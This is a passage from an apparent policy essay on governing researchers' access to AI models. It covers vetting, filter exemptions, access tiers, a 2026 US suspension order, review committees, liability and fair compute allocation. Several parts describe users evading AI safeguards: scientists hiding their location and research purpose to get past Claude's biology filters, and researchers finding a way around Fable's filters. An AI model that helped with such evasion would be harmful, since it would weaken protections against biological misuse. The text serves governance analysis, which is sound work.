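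The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also reports that the scientists bypassed Claude's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In May 2026, one of them asked for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions, countries or specific biological agents involved, partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

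The scientists may have been working on weapons, or they may have been ordinary researchers in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. If they were ordinary researchers, they hid their location to use the model and their subject to get past the filter, and Anthropic banned them for doing roughly what virologists elsewhere do openly. The published details don't show which explanation is right, and it may differ among the five cases.

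The cases do not show that a verification programme has failed. An identity check might well have stopped these scientists, since they had to conceal where they were. The cases also do not show how common the problem is, which the refusal rule depends on. Anthropic said that its report covers the most notable activity, not typical misuse, according to WDBO. The rule also depends on how many scientists asked similar questions for harmless reasons, and nobody has published that number.

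The cases show that a credential reveals little about purpose. Anthropic had a team of investigators and records of what the scientists asked, and it still couldn't tell what the scientists intended. Someone reading a two-page application is unlikely to do better. The chikungunya case is a particular problem for NTI's fourth level, at which a developer may accept grant papers as evidence of a legitimate project, because the scientist was trying to write a grant application. If the application had succeeded, the award letter would have proved that somebody had funded the work, but little about what the results were for.

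An employer's vouching has a similar limit. If a government runs a weapons programme inside a research institute, the institute will confirm its scientist's identity, and the host must then rely on sanctions lists and its own judgement of the institute. A single employee can also deceive an honest institution. Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, would have passed almost any check of identity, employer or professional standing. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

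Credentials therefore indicate safety only on average. That justifies giving verified researchers more access than strangers, but not unrestricted access. Gounder (2026) also notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the scientists voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place. Another company with the same records could have let the work continue.

### Filters that are switched off

Exemptions from guardrails can extend beyond outside researchers. A disclosure in August 2026 revealed that biological filters had been off for conversations with contractors. This is a problem even if nobody misused the exemption, because a filter that is off produces no alerts. Its records look the same whether an exempt user spent a month checking spelling or asking about toxins.

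An operator can leave the filter running for exempt users and turn off only the blocking. The alerts then show what the exemption is being used for, and reviewers can compare them with the approved project. The operator can also send a known test request from every type of account each week. If an ordinary account gets an answer that the filter should have blocked, somebody has created an exemption by accident or forgotten to end one.

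Universities that use a gateway could easily extend an exemption to people the developer hasn't approved. Suppose a developer approves a university's virology group, and the gateway sends every request under one account. The exemption would then also cover 300 first-year biology students who use the same gateway. The university needs a separate key for the virologists and has to make sure the gateway uses it only for them.

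### Narrow grants with an end date

The usual way to limit the harm a malicious insider could do is to lift fewer restrictions for each researcher. An exemption could cover one project, such as mutations that help influenza escape a vaccine, and leave the filters in place for toxins, explosives and every other virus. A malicious influenza specialist would still get help with influenza, where she is most dangerous but needs help least. She would get no extra help with fields she doesn't know, where she could learn more from a model.

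An institute that hosts an open-weight model could try this now. It could use a configurable filter, such as Wang and Li's, to apply one setting to the influenza project and another to everyone else. The filter's categories would have to separate influenza from other viruses, and the institute would have to test that the filter follows them. If the university uses a commercial model, it can ask for a narrow exemption, but the developer decides whether to offer one.

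Narrow grants work poorly for some research. A virologist may start with influenza and later find that the interesting comparison is with a coronavirus. If changing the grant takes six weeks, she will probably ask for broad permission next time. She may also move the work to an open-weight model with no monitoring, which would be worse for safety than a slightly wider grant. A reviewer who can approve a small change within a day or two may do more for safety than a precise list of permitted topics.

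Expiry dates are a simple way to limit the number of unused accounts. Suppose a programme approves 2,000 researchers a year, and each needs access for six months. If the grants end on time, about 1,000 are active at any moment. If each lasts five years because nobody ends it, the number rises to 10,000, and nine in ten of those accounts serve no current project. Each unused account is another login that someone could steal. A renewal form asking whether the project is still running and who is still working on it would remove most of them.

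Revoking access works partly by deterrence, because a verified researcher has a career to lose and knows that the host can trace her requests. That should discourage someone who is curious or careless, or who has been exaggerating the purpose of a project. It will do less to discourage someone who is backed by a government or doesn't expect to continue their career. Revoking access also can't undo what a user has already learned, such as a protocol.

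Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of revocations, so that a person or institution that loses access on one platform can't simply move to another. That seems right for proven misuse, but the five cases show that a company may ban someone without knowing whether they did anything wrong. If other companies acted on that ban, a researcher could lose most of the tools of her field over an unresolved suspicion. Hosts that share a list should therefore record why they revoked access and how sure they were, and let the person answer before other hosts act on the entry.

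## Who decides on access and guardrails

If a company bans a researcher over an unresolved suspicion, she needs someone to complain to. It may not be obvious who that is if she reached the model through her university's gateway, because several institutions each control part of her access and none can restore it alone. The company closed the account, the university had vouched for her, and a government may have told the company whom to exclude.

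Sharing a model means deciding which model to offer, who may use it, which requests it should refuse, and who hears appeals. The developer, the institute, the state and the users all have some claim to take part in these decisions, each for different reasons.

| | Expertise | Accountability | Conflict of interest | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows what the model can do and how its filters fail | To customers, investors and regulators | Earns money from use, loses reputation from misuse | Complete on its own servers, almost none over downloaded weights |
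| Institute | Knows its researchers, projects and laboratories | To funders, staff and students | Wants grants and publications, fears scandal | Controls accounts, budgets and its own filters |
| State | Has intelligence services and its own testers | To courts and voters, often slowly | May favour national companies or punish critics | Can compel companies and institutes on its territory |
| Users | Know what the work requires | To employers and colleagues | Want their own requests approved | Can complain or switch models |

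### Choosing models and users

The engineers at Fontys chose the models. Huijts and Suilen report that the engineers added Claude Sonnet 4.5 the day after its release, to test how fast they could do it, and dropped Mistral Small because two larger Mistral models gave better value. When a research group asked for a particular model for searching text, the engineers supplied a comparable one. They had no written criteria, although users assumed that the selection reflected educational and ethical goals.

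The institute has the best claim to decide on access and guardrails, because it pays for the models and has to find a replacement when one fails. The developer knows more about its own model but earns money from selling it. Engineers shouldn't decide alone, since a model that runs only in the United States raises questions of privacy as well as cost. The state needs a say only when a model is dangerous enough to affect people outside the university.

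For most models, the institute should also decide who gets an account, since it knows its researchers best. But it benefits from their grants, so it has some reason to be lenient about access. For a model that could help someone cause serious harm, the developer or the state can reasonably set the minimum check and leave the institute to supply the evidence.

In practice, each party can refuse, and no other party can overrule it. *After the Award* (2026) describes one result, the authorization gap, in which a researcher wins access from a company and then still needs her own institution's permission to use it. Wrongful refusals also add up. If a developer, an institute and a regulator each wrongly turned down one legitimate request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 27 per cent of legitimate requests would be refused by at least one of them.

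### Refusals and appeals

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a developer should limit what its model can do, but that the organisation that authorises an action and answers for it should decide whether the action goes ahead. Otherwise the developer has what he calls "authority without consequence". The developer can't know, for instance, that a hospital's contract forbids sending a certain file abroad. Wang writes about businesses, and he has an interest in the answer because he recommends a framework from his own earlier work.

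His argument works when the university bears the loss. If an agent emails 400 interview participants by mistake, the university has to apologise to them, so it should decide whether agents may send email. The argument doesn't apply to pathogens, because if the model helps someone release a dangerous virus, most of the people harmed will have no connection with the university or the developer. Of the four parties, only the state answers to those people, however imperfectly, so it has the strongest claim to set a minimum that every service must meet. Wang also accepts strong control by developers over the release of the most capable models.

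The institute should decide on access and guardrails above that minimum, because it can tell a historian who pastes in propaganda from a student who wants to write it. In practice, it can decide this only for models it hosts itself.

Appeals are the least developed part of the system. A developer usually hears appeals against its own refusals, which is a conflict of interest, though it may be the only party that can see what triggered its filter. A university can't reverse the refusal, but it can forward the researcher's evidence and has more influence than she does when pressing for an answer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours several partly independent centres of control that monitor one another, and calls on AI companies to publish registers of their decisions. A register would let a researcher who is appealing a refusal see whether similar projects had received the same answer.

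### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The US government then learned of the Amazon researchers' way around Fable's filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the flaw was too narrow to justify recalling the model.

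At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone.

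Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that his letter did not mention Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

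Lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable's users receive only answers to their prompts, not the weights. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein finds that backing at least plausible, partly because some answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. A lawsuit was filed on 23 June, but Fable was back eight days later, so a court was unlikely to help anyone who needed the model in the meantime.

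The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the flaw was, although most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. The government also had a conflict of interest. It had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court over that, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Both sides accepted that a government may sometimes block a model. Anthropic wanted a statute to govern such decisions through a transparent and fair process, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write one.

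### What a university could have done

If a Dutch university had started a long experiment with Fable on 11 June, its requests would have begun to fail late the following night, and it would have had no access to the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the gateway could have switched to Opus 4.8, but the results would then have come from two different models. The university's own approvals, budgets and consent forms would have made no difference. The university wasn't a party to the order, so it would have had no obvious way to challenge it, and Anthropic couldn't have made an exception. The EU was affected too. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that it lost this access within days.

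American universities lost Fable as well. If Anthropic had tried to restore it for US citizens only, its customers might have had to check their users' citizenship. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A university login may show that someone is a doctoral student without showing her citizenship. Lutnick's letter of 26 June covered the listed institutions and "their foreign national employees", wording that might leave out a foreign student on a scholarship.

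R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, because the company could switch the models off worldwide in one evening. The objection does hold for downloaded weights, since an open-weight model on the Dutch university's own machines would still have been running on Saturday morning.

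An institute that buys access can partly prepare by testing a substitute for each important model and warning researchers when an experiment depends on a model that could become unavailable.

### Letting regulators run the tiers

The June order was an improvised use of state power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a permanent system in which regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, and not developers, decide who may use which models.

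Their first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously and usually download. The second, for research and development, contains more capable models, with identified users and records of use. The third contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use and whose weights would stay private.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

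**T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}**

For example, a small model that runs a fermenter overnight without supervision might score 1 for capability but 3 for autonomy, which would put it in the third tier. Toh and Jain also describe the breadth of access as a number X between 0 (nobody) and 1 (anonymous download), with an upper limit B:

**X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)**

B may never rise as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and may never fall as demonstrated safety improves. This rule limits the direction in which B can change, but doesn't set how strict a regulator must be. A regulator could comply by giving every university access to a frontier model, or by giving access to twelve laboratories.

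One advantage of the proposal is that a regulator doesn't earn money from each new user. It would also have to publish its criteria, which nobody did before 12 June. But a tier applies to a whole system, while the danger depends largely on the request. The most capable general models would all belong in the third tier, so a historian who can subscribe to Fable today would need to work for a vetted organisation to summarise letters with it. A second-tier model would probably be good enough for her summaries, as Toh and Jain could reply, but it is less likely to be enough for a mathematician with a hard but harmless problem.

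Another difficulty is keeping up with changes to the models. Toh and Jain criticise statutory thresholds as slow and coarse, and prefer certification by an independent body. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals changed so much between May and July that a certificate issued in May would soon have been out of date.

Toh and Jain also compare their proposed international body to the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Companies follow those standards voluntarily because their products would otherwise not connect with everyone else's, but a developer that ignored an access tier would gain customers. Toh and Jain admit that some developers will publish weights regardless, that weights leak, and that restricting the best models concentrates power.

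The June order also weakens the case for trusting a national regulator, because the government that sent the letter would probably appoint the regulator's staff. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and court review would reduce that risk. Even then, a regulator is better suited to deciding which models need restricted access than to judging individual researchers, whom it would know mainly through paperwork from their institutes.

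### BigScience, where researchers set the terms

BigScience was a research collaboration that built BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, in 2021 and 2022. It grew out of talks between Hugging Face and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and more than 1,000 researchers took part, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025).

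*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes a project whose participants made decisions by consensus. They divided the work among at first 10 and later 30 groups, on topics such as training data, evaluation and law. Before moving on, a group had to address the concerns of anyone who was directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. The participants also wrote an ethical charter, alternating live meetings with written comments, and adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the meetings but left less room to discuss individual points.

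The BigScience participants then wrote a licence that set conditions on how others could use BLOOM. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stronger Together* that charters often state principles without explaining how to put them into practice. They recommend combining a charter with a licence and technical documentation, as BigScience did. Several of them worked on BigScience, so their account is sympathetic to the project.

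Even so, the researchers didn't control everything. The supercomputer's schedule set the deadline for the training data, so groups that needed one another's results often had to work at the same time. And once people could download BLOOM, the licence was hard to enforce, as any licence on open weights is.

A university could consult people before setting the rules, as BigScience did. Huijts and Suilen similarly suggest that students help write the policies they will follow. Consensus works less well for a disputed exemption, because any refusal would need the applicant's agreement.

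### A procedure inside an institute

Someone has to be responsible for deciding on access and guardrails. Huijts and Suilen recommend an AI Officer who reports to the institution's leadership, because their engineers lacked the authority to set policy and administrators couldn't judge technical claims. The role can belong to one person or a small team, as long as researchers know whom to ask.

During the Fontys pilot, engineers reviewed requests for API access. They asked for a specific purpose, evidence that the applicant had first tried a local model, an estimate of use and, for students, a supervisor's approval. They typically took one or two working days to approve requests that met these standards. Having to explain a project discouraged people who simply wanted the most expensive model. One such applicant had written little more than "please unlock GPT-5". But the engineers' standards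 varied, and their emails were a poor record of why they approved or refused requests.

Most requests can be approved without a committee. Ahmed and colleagues report a proposal from the Delft meeting for "green lanes", pre-approved routes for low-risk uses. The owner could use one to turn off the hateful-language filter for a historian on the day of the request. Requests that involve dual-use research or sensitive data would go to a committee.

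The institute could build that committee on one it already has. The closest match is a data access committee, which decides whether named people may use a sensitive resource for a stated purpose. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for restricted downloads of model weights, and cite the biomedical data repositories dbGaP and UK Biobank as examples. Other committees fit less well. A biosafety committee knows pathogens and laboratories but normally reviews physical experiments, and an ethics committee is used to protecting study participants, while a filter exemption may involve none. The institute could follow the procedure of a data access committee and give its biosafety officer a seat.

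The committee should publish its criteria, so that applicants know what to send:

- what the research is for, and who will do it
- which requests the filter blocks
- what help existing tools and models already give
- the smallest change to the filter that would be enough
- when the exemption should end

Ten working days is a reasonable limit for a decision. If the committee misses it, the request should go straight to the people who hear appeals, because automatic approval would be reckless and automatic refusal would reward delay. When the committee refuses a request, it should state in writing which criterion the request failed and what would change the decision. Whoever hears the appeal must not have taken part in the original decision.

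### One request from start to finish

In this invented example, a university hosts an open-weight model behind a configurable filter. The group that studies how influenza escapes vaccines asks the university to turn off the biology filter for four people for a year.

The owner sees that the work is dual-use research, so it can't take the green lane. She asks the group for 60 recent prompts and reruns them. The filter blocks 27. Of these, 18 ask about published mutations, 6 ask the model to rank untested mutations, and 3 ask for steps for growing altered viruses.

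The committee meets on the eighth working day. Its five members are the biosafety officer, a virologist, a data security specialist, an ethicist and a historian who uses the service. The virologist has written papers with the group's leader, so she answers questions but doesn't vote.

The other four approve the questions about published mutations, because the answers are in the scientific literature. They refuse the growing steps because the group loses little without them, since it already has trained staff and approved protocols, and a leaked answer could help someone who has neither. They also refuse the rankings, by three votes to one, because a list of promising mutations might help someone make a virus that resists vaccines.

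The exemption covers influenza only and lasts six months. The four researchers get their own key. The filter keeps scoring their prompts, and the service stores the scores without the text. The group receives the decision and the reasons the next day.

The group appeals against the refusal of rankings. It argues that vaccine makers have to anticipate mutations before they spread, and that anyone can already download a specialised program that ranks them. The vice-rector for research hears the appeal with two specialists from other universities. They test the program and the model on 40 mutations with known effects. The program classifies 31 correctly and the model 30.

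This result weakens both sides' arguments. The model adds almost no risk, but it also adds little scientific benefit beyond the convenience of asking questions in ordinary language. The panel allows the rankings because refusing them would protect nobody. It also requires a new test whenever the service changes its model, since a stronger one might do much better than the program. The whole process has taken 22 working days.

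If the university had bought the model through an API, all this work would only have produced an application to the developer.

### Liability for a model the institute hosts

If one of the four researchers misuses the exemption and somebody gets hurt, the researcher is clearly responsible, but it is much less clear who else is. Ahmed and colleagues list the developer, the service's operator, the institution and the user as candidates.

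If the model is misused, each party could blame another. The developer could say that its licence for the weights forbade the misuse and that the university chose the filter. The university could say that the developer trained the dangerous ability into the model and that the researcher broke the rules. A computing centre that hosts the model for several universities, as GWDG does, could say that it only followed its client's instructions.

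Whether an institute is liable for harm will depend on national law and on the facts. A court would probably consider whether the institute could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable care. An institute that fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals would be harder to defend than one that left them in place. An institute also can't rely on having kept the default settings as a defence, because many open-weight models come without any filter.

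The committee's written reasons could help the university by showing that it took care, but could also hurt it by showing that it had foreseen the danger. The committee should still write them down, since an exemption that nobody can explain would look worse. Before the service opens, the institute and any outside operator should agree in their contract who investigates an incident, who can suspend an account and whose insurance pays.

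### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and European institutes sometimes hope this will spare them most of these questions. A model that a laboratory trains to predict protein structures and uses only in its own experiments would normally be exempt.

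A general chat model isn't exempt just because a scientist uses it. Its developer built it for many purposes, and according to the Act's preamble, such systems remain subject to the law when researchers use them. Kimi-K3 at Eindhoven and Claude behind the Fontys gateway are therefore very unlikely to be exempt.

A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before anyone puts a system on the market or into service. A university could rely on it while building a tutoring program in the laboratory. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so it may no longer apply once the university tries the program on real students. It ends when the program becomes a regular service.

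Falling outside the exemption often adds fewer duties than one might expect, because most of the Act's heavier duties concern uses that it classes as high-risk. These include grading students and selecting applicants, but not summarising papers or writing analysis scripts. For high-risk uses, the institution that deploys a system has its own duties, including human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs, though Wang notes that it may organise its own staff and resources for the oversight. A university that offers one shared model for both research and grading needs to separate the two uses, because they can carry very different duties.

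Ahmed and colleagues found that the people who run these services were still unsure what the Act would mean in practice for academic providers. The exemption applies only to the AI Act, so a laboratory whose model is exempt still needs a lawful basis under European privacy law to train it on patients' records.

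## What equal access requires

The influenza group got its exemption because its university had a biosafety officer, a data security specialist and a vice-rector who could bring in outside experts. Virologists at a small college could meet the same published criteria and still be unable to get an exemption, because their college couldn't form the required committee. Whether the two groups have equal access depends on whether that means facing the same criteria or having the same chance of getting an exemption.

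### Eligibility, shares and ability

Equal eligibility means every researcher may apply on the same terms. An equal share means everyone admitted receives the same amount of capacity, such as tokens or GPU hours. Equal ability means researchers with comparable projects can carry them out.

A university might let every researcher use its model and give each 1 million tokens a month, so that eligibility and shares are both equal. A philosopher who checks translations uses 100,000 tokens. A sociologist with 2,000 interview transcripts of 10,000 tokens each needs 20 million, so her project takes 20 months. If the university gives her all 20 million at once, both can do their research, but their shares are no longer equal.

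Users can also get equal shares under a plan that not everyone is eligible for. Every free seat in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) has the same features, but the plan covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields, so a historian is very unlikely to qualify.

Public computing in the United States comes closer to equal eligibility, but its use is very unequal. ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that allocates time on shared supercomputers, has served more than 2,000 institutions in all 50 states. Yet *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that R1 universities, those with the most research activity, accounted for about 71 per cent of users and three-quarters of computing time on such national resources from 2014 to 2023. That doesn't prove the system is unfair, since these universities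 also employ many of the people who need supercomputers.

Some of the gap probably comes from a lack of staff. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* describes basic shortages of research scientists and technical support at mid- and lower-tier research universities, and argues that more advanced GPUs won't solve them. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 survey by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, likewise found that AI researchers worried more about talent and data than about computing.

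Equal ability matters most for research, but no institute can promise it without limit. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) rejects a general entitlement to unlimited computing. Its standard is whether universities keep enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. A shared service could use a similar standard and give each sound project enough to finish. Someone would then have to judge which projects are sound and how much they need, which creates paperwork that a flat quota avoids.

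### From an award to permitted use

In *After the Award*, the chemist Olga Lavinda studied one way eligible researchers fail to get usable access. On 19 September 2026, she saved the public pages of 15 programmes that offer academic researchers AI models or computing, and ten met her criteria. AI companies ran six of the ten, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. The statements on each programme's pages were then classified in two separate passes, both assisted by a language model.

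| Finding | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| States explicit eligibility rules | 9 |
| Accepts only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Doesn't state how long access lasts | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Doesn't state who is liable | 5 or 7, depending on the pass |
| Shows no clear route from award to use without the institution's help | 8 or 9, depending on the pass |

Both passes found only three hidden conditions of admission across the ten programmes, though Lavinda had expected many, such as a step that only the university could complete. A researcher can therefore usually tell whether she may apply. It is harder to learn how long access will last, who is responsible for the students she adds, or whether earlier winners used their awards. Three programmes had some measure of use, but OpenAI's qualified only on general figures about ChatGPT in science, not on data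 about its award holders.

The two findings with ranges are the weakest. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of classifications, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The passes scored 1 on duration and type of institution, but only 0.36 on liability and 0.28 on the route from award to use. The figure of eight or nine programmes also combines confirmed problems with unclear ones. Only one pass confirmed any problem, in a single programme, and the other pass rated that problem as only possible. Two model-assisted passes may also agree because they make the same mistake. The programmes were mostly American, and their terms change quickly.

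Lavinda also described her own award, a workspace with 25 seats. Her university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with published papers and public data, and what approval they would need. An automated system created a ticket, but she had received no substantive reply eighteen days later, or by the time she published the study.

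This account, including the date of the request, relies on the word of the person who was waiting. The university may have been working on an answer, and 18 days isn't very long for an IT office in September. One case can't show how common such delays are, but this one shows that an award can go unused even though nobody has refused anything.

Waiting also uses up the award. Anthropic's free seats last 12 months from sign-up, and the company may close an account left unused for 90 days. If a university takes four months to decide, the research group loses at least a third of its free year.

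The University of Maryland's engineering school dealt with the same plan much faster. It published instructions, *Claude Team for Scientists*, on 1 September 2026, five days after Anthropic launched the offer. The page lists who qualifies, which classes of data they may enter and whom to email with questions. It probably took a few hours to write, and later applicants don't have to work out how to apply on their own.

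### Checks that need staff

A safe laboratory can still fail a safety check because its institution lacks the staff to complete it. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The person who signs must have authority to sign for the whole organisation. The organisation agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a successful claim, but government bodies that can't lawfully accept this condition are exempt from it.

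These are sensible precautions for a model that could help someone alter a pathogen. A large university already employs lawyers, security staff and a biosafety officer who can carry them out. At a college with three biologists, one of them would probably have to do most of this work. Feldman and colleagues built their vetting scheme on the hiring, training, biosafety and ethics reviews that research institutions already run, to avoid new bureaucracy. The scheme therefore adds little burden for institutions with good reviews but puts the others at a greater disadvantage.

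Much of the work of applying is the same however many people will use the model. If an application takes 60 hours, that is 18 minutes per person at a university with 200 biologists and 20 hours per person at the college, which has three. Allen and Taufer describe the same problem with research grants. Where a university has too few administrators, researchers do the budgets and compliance work themselves, often on top of heavy teaching.

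Before refusing a small institution access, a developer could ask whether the institution would qualify if someone else did the paperwork. If it has trained staff, approved protocols and a secure laboratory, and lacks only a lawyer, refusing it does little for safety.

### Country, field, language and price

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences, is easier to get in the United States than elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a laboratory at an American university can apply through an academic plan even if the university has no contract with the company, while a Dutch or Kenyan laboratory can apply only through an organisation that has a business agreement. The academic plan doesn't include the API, so American laboratories on it still get less than a university with full approval. A researcher's citizenship can matter too, as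 it did in the June order against foreign users of Fable.

OpenAI also runs a general free-access programme for researchers in supported countries and seven scientific fields, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. None of those fields is in the social sciences or humanities, so the sociologist with 2,000 transcripts can't apply, although summarising text is one of the things these models do best. Earlier applicants also needed a recent paper on one of three preprint servers, which favoured fields where people post drafts. Doctoral students could join by invitation but couldn't apply themselves.

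*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) names language as one source of inequality in AI-assisted science, and a token quota can make this inequality worse. Models usually split text in less common languages into more tokens. If an Amharic text takes three times as many tokens as its English translation, a scholar of Ethiopian history can process only a third as much material in Amharic as in English on the same quota.

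Researchers without a budget often rely on the free versions of commercial models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies can slow or withdraw these at any time, which is a particular problem halfway through an experiment. Anthropic's free seats still require a valid payment method.

Researchers often cannot run a model themselves instead. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The situation in Africa seems much worse. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent of the continent's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex tasks, but it takes that figure from another publication, so the figure is best read as a rough indication.

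### Dividing a service that is too small

If an institute removed these barriers, more people would use its model, which can answer only so many requests at once. Ahmed and colleagues report that once agents became more common, Blablador needed rate limits, which cap how much a user can send in a given time. SURF's AI Hub had a similar experience. Agents call a model so often that a few people running them can slow the service for everyone else.

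In a hypothetical example, a service has a capacity of 100 units, and four groups want 10, 20, 50 and 80. They want 160 in total, so at least one group will get less than it wants.

| Group wants | Fixed cap of 25 | Max-min fairness | Proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 31.25 |
| 80 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Left unused | 20 | 0 | 0 |

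A fixed cap of 25 units per group is the simplest rule, but it leaves 20 units idle while two groups are waiting. Under max-min fairness, the service also starts by offering each group 25 units. The two smallest groups need only 10 and 20, which leaves 15 and 5 unused. The service splits those 20 units between the two larger groups, which get 35 each. No group could then receive more unless a group with the same amount or less gave some up.

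Proportional sharing gives each group the same fraction of what it asked for. Here the fraction is 100/160, or 62.5 per cent. The largest group gets much more than it would under max-min fairness, and all the others get less.

Groups can cheat the two rules in different ways. Under proportional sharing, the largest group could claim to need 160 units instead of 80 and would get 66.7 instead of 50. Under max-min fairness, the group would still get 35 if it told the same lie, but it could split itself into two accounts that each ask for 40. It would then get 46.7 units in total, and the group that wants 50 would drop from 35 to 23.3. An institute that uses max-min fairness should therefore count verified projects rather than accounts.

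Neither proportional sharing nor max-min fairness guarantees that any group can finish its work. Summarising 35 of 80 transcripts is useful, but completing 44 per cent of a training run may be worthless. If each group needs its full amount, nobody finishes under proportional sharing and two groups finish under max-min fairness. Serving the smallest requests first would give the groups 10, 20, 50 and 20, so three would finish. The group with the largest request would have to wait, and it should go first next month because otherwise it may never finish anything.

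Scheduling can ease the shortage. Ahmed and colleagues mention a ten-week engineering course at Delft whose 300 students need steady access throughout. A researcher processing an archive can usually wait until night. An institute could apply max-min fairness during the day and run large jobs overnight.

Public computing centres usually judge large requests on merit. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which coordinates the country's public research computing, awarded 84 per cent of the ordinary processor capacity requested in its 2025 competition but 31 per cent of the GPU capacity. Scientists score each project, and technical staff check whether the request is realistic. The Alliance says applicants struggle to estimate their GPU needs and mostly ask for more than they use. It therefore considers how much GPU time a group has used before. This discourages inflated requests but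 favours groups that already have access.

The competition has a minimum request, partly to limit the number of applications to review. For GPUs, the minimum is worth about $29,000 a year by the Alliance's cost estimate. Groups that need less can use spare capacity without applying, but they have no guaranteed amount and often wait longer. The competition assigned only 70 per cent of GPU capacity in 2025, which left some for these groups. This compromise is reasonable because reviewing a $500 request might cost more than granting it.

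Some universities give priority to groups that help pay for the machines. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) warns that this can turn differences in funding between disciplines into differences in access to computing. For example, a philosophy department with no equipment grants would always have lower priority than the groups that had paid.

A subscription seat can't be divided, so OpenAI used a lottery. According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats by August 2026 and planned to draw the first 10,000 from eligible applicants. If all 65,000 seats were eligible, about 15 per cent would be in the first draw. A lottery needs no reviewers and gives a famous professor no advantage over an unknown one, but it doesn't account for how each applicant would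 use the seat.

The seats have since become more modest. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the July announcement, promised GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and places for up to four collaborators. Researchers who apply for themselves now get three seats on the cheaper Plus plan, including their own. This spreads the same number of seats over more groups, but a mathematician who needs the strongest model may have lost the part of the offer they needed.

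### Equal access to dangerous capabilities

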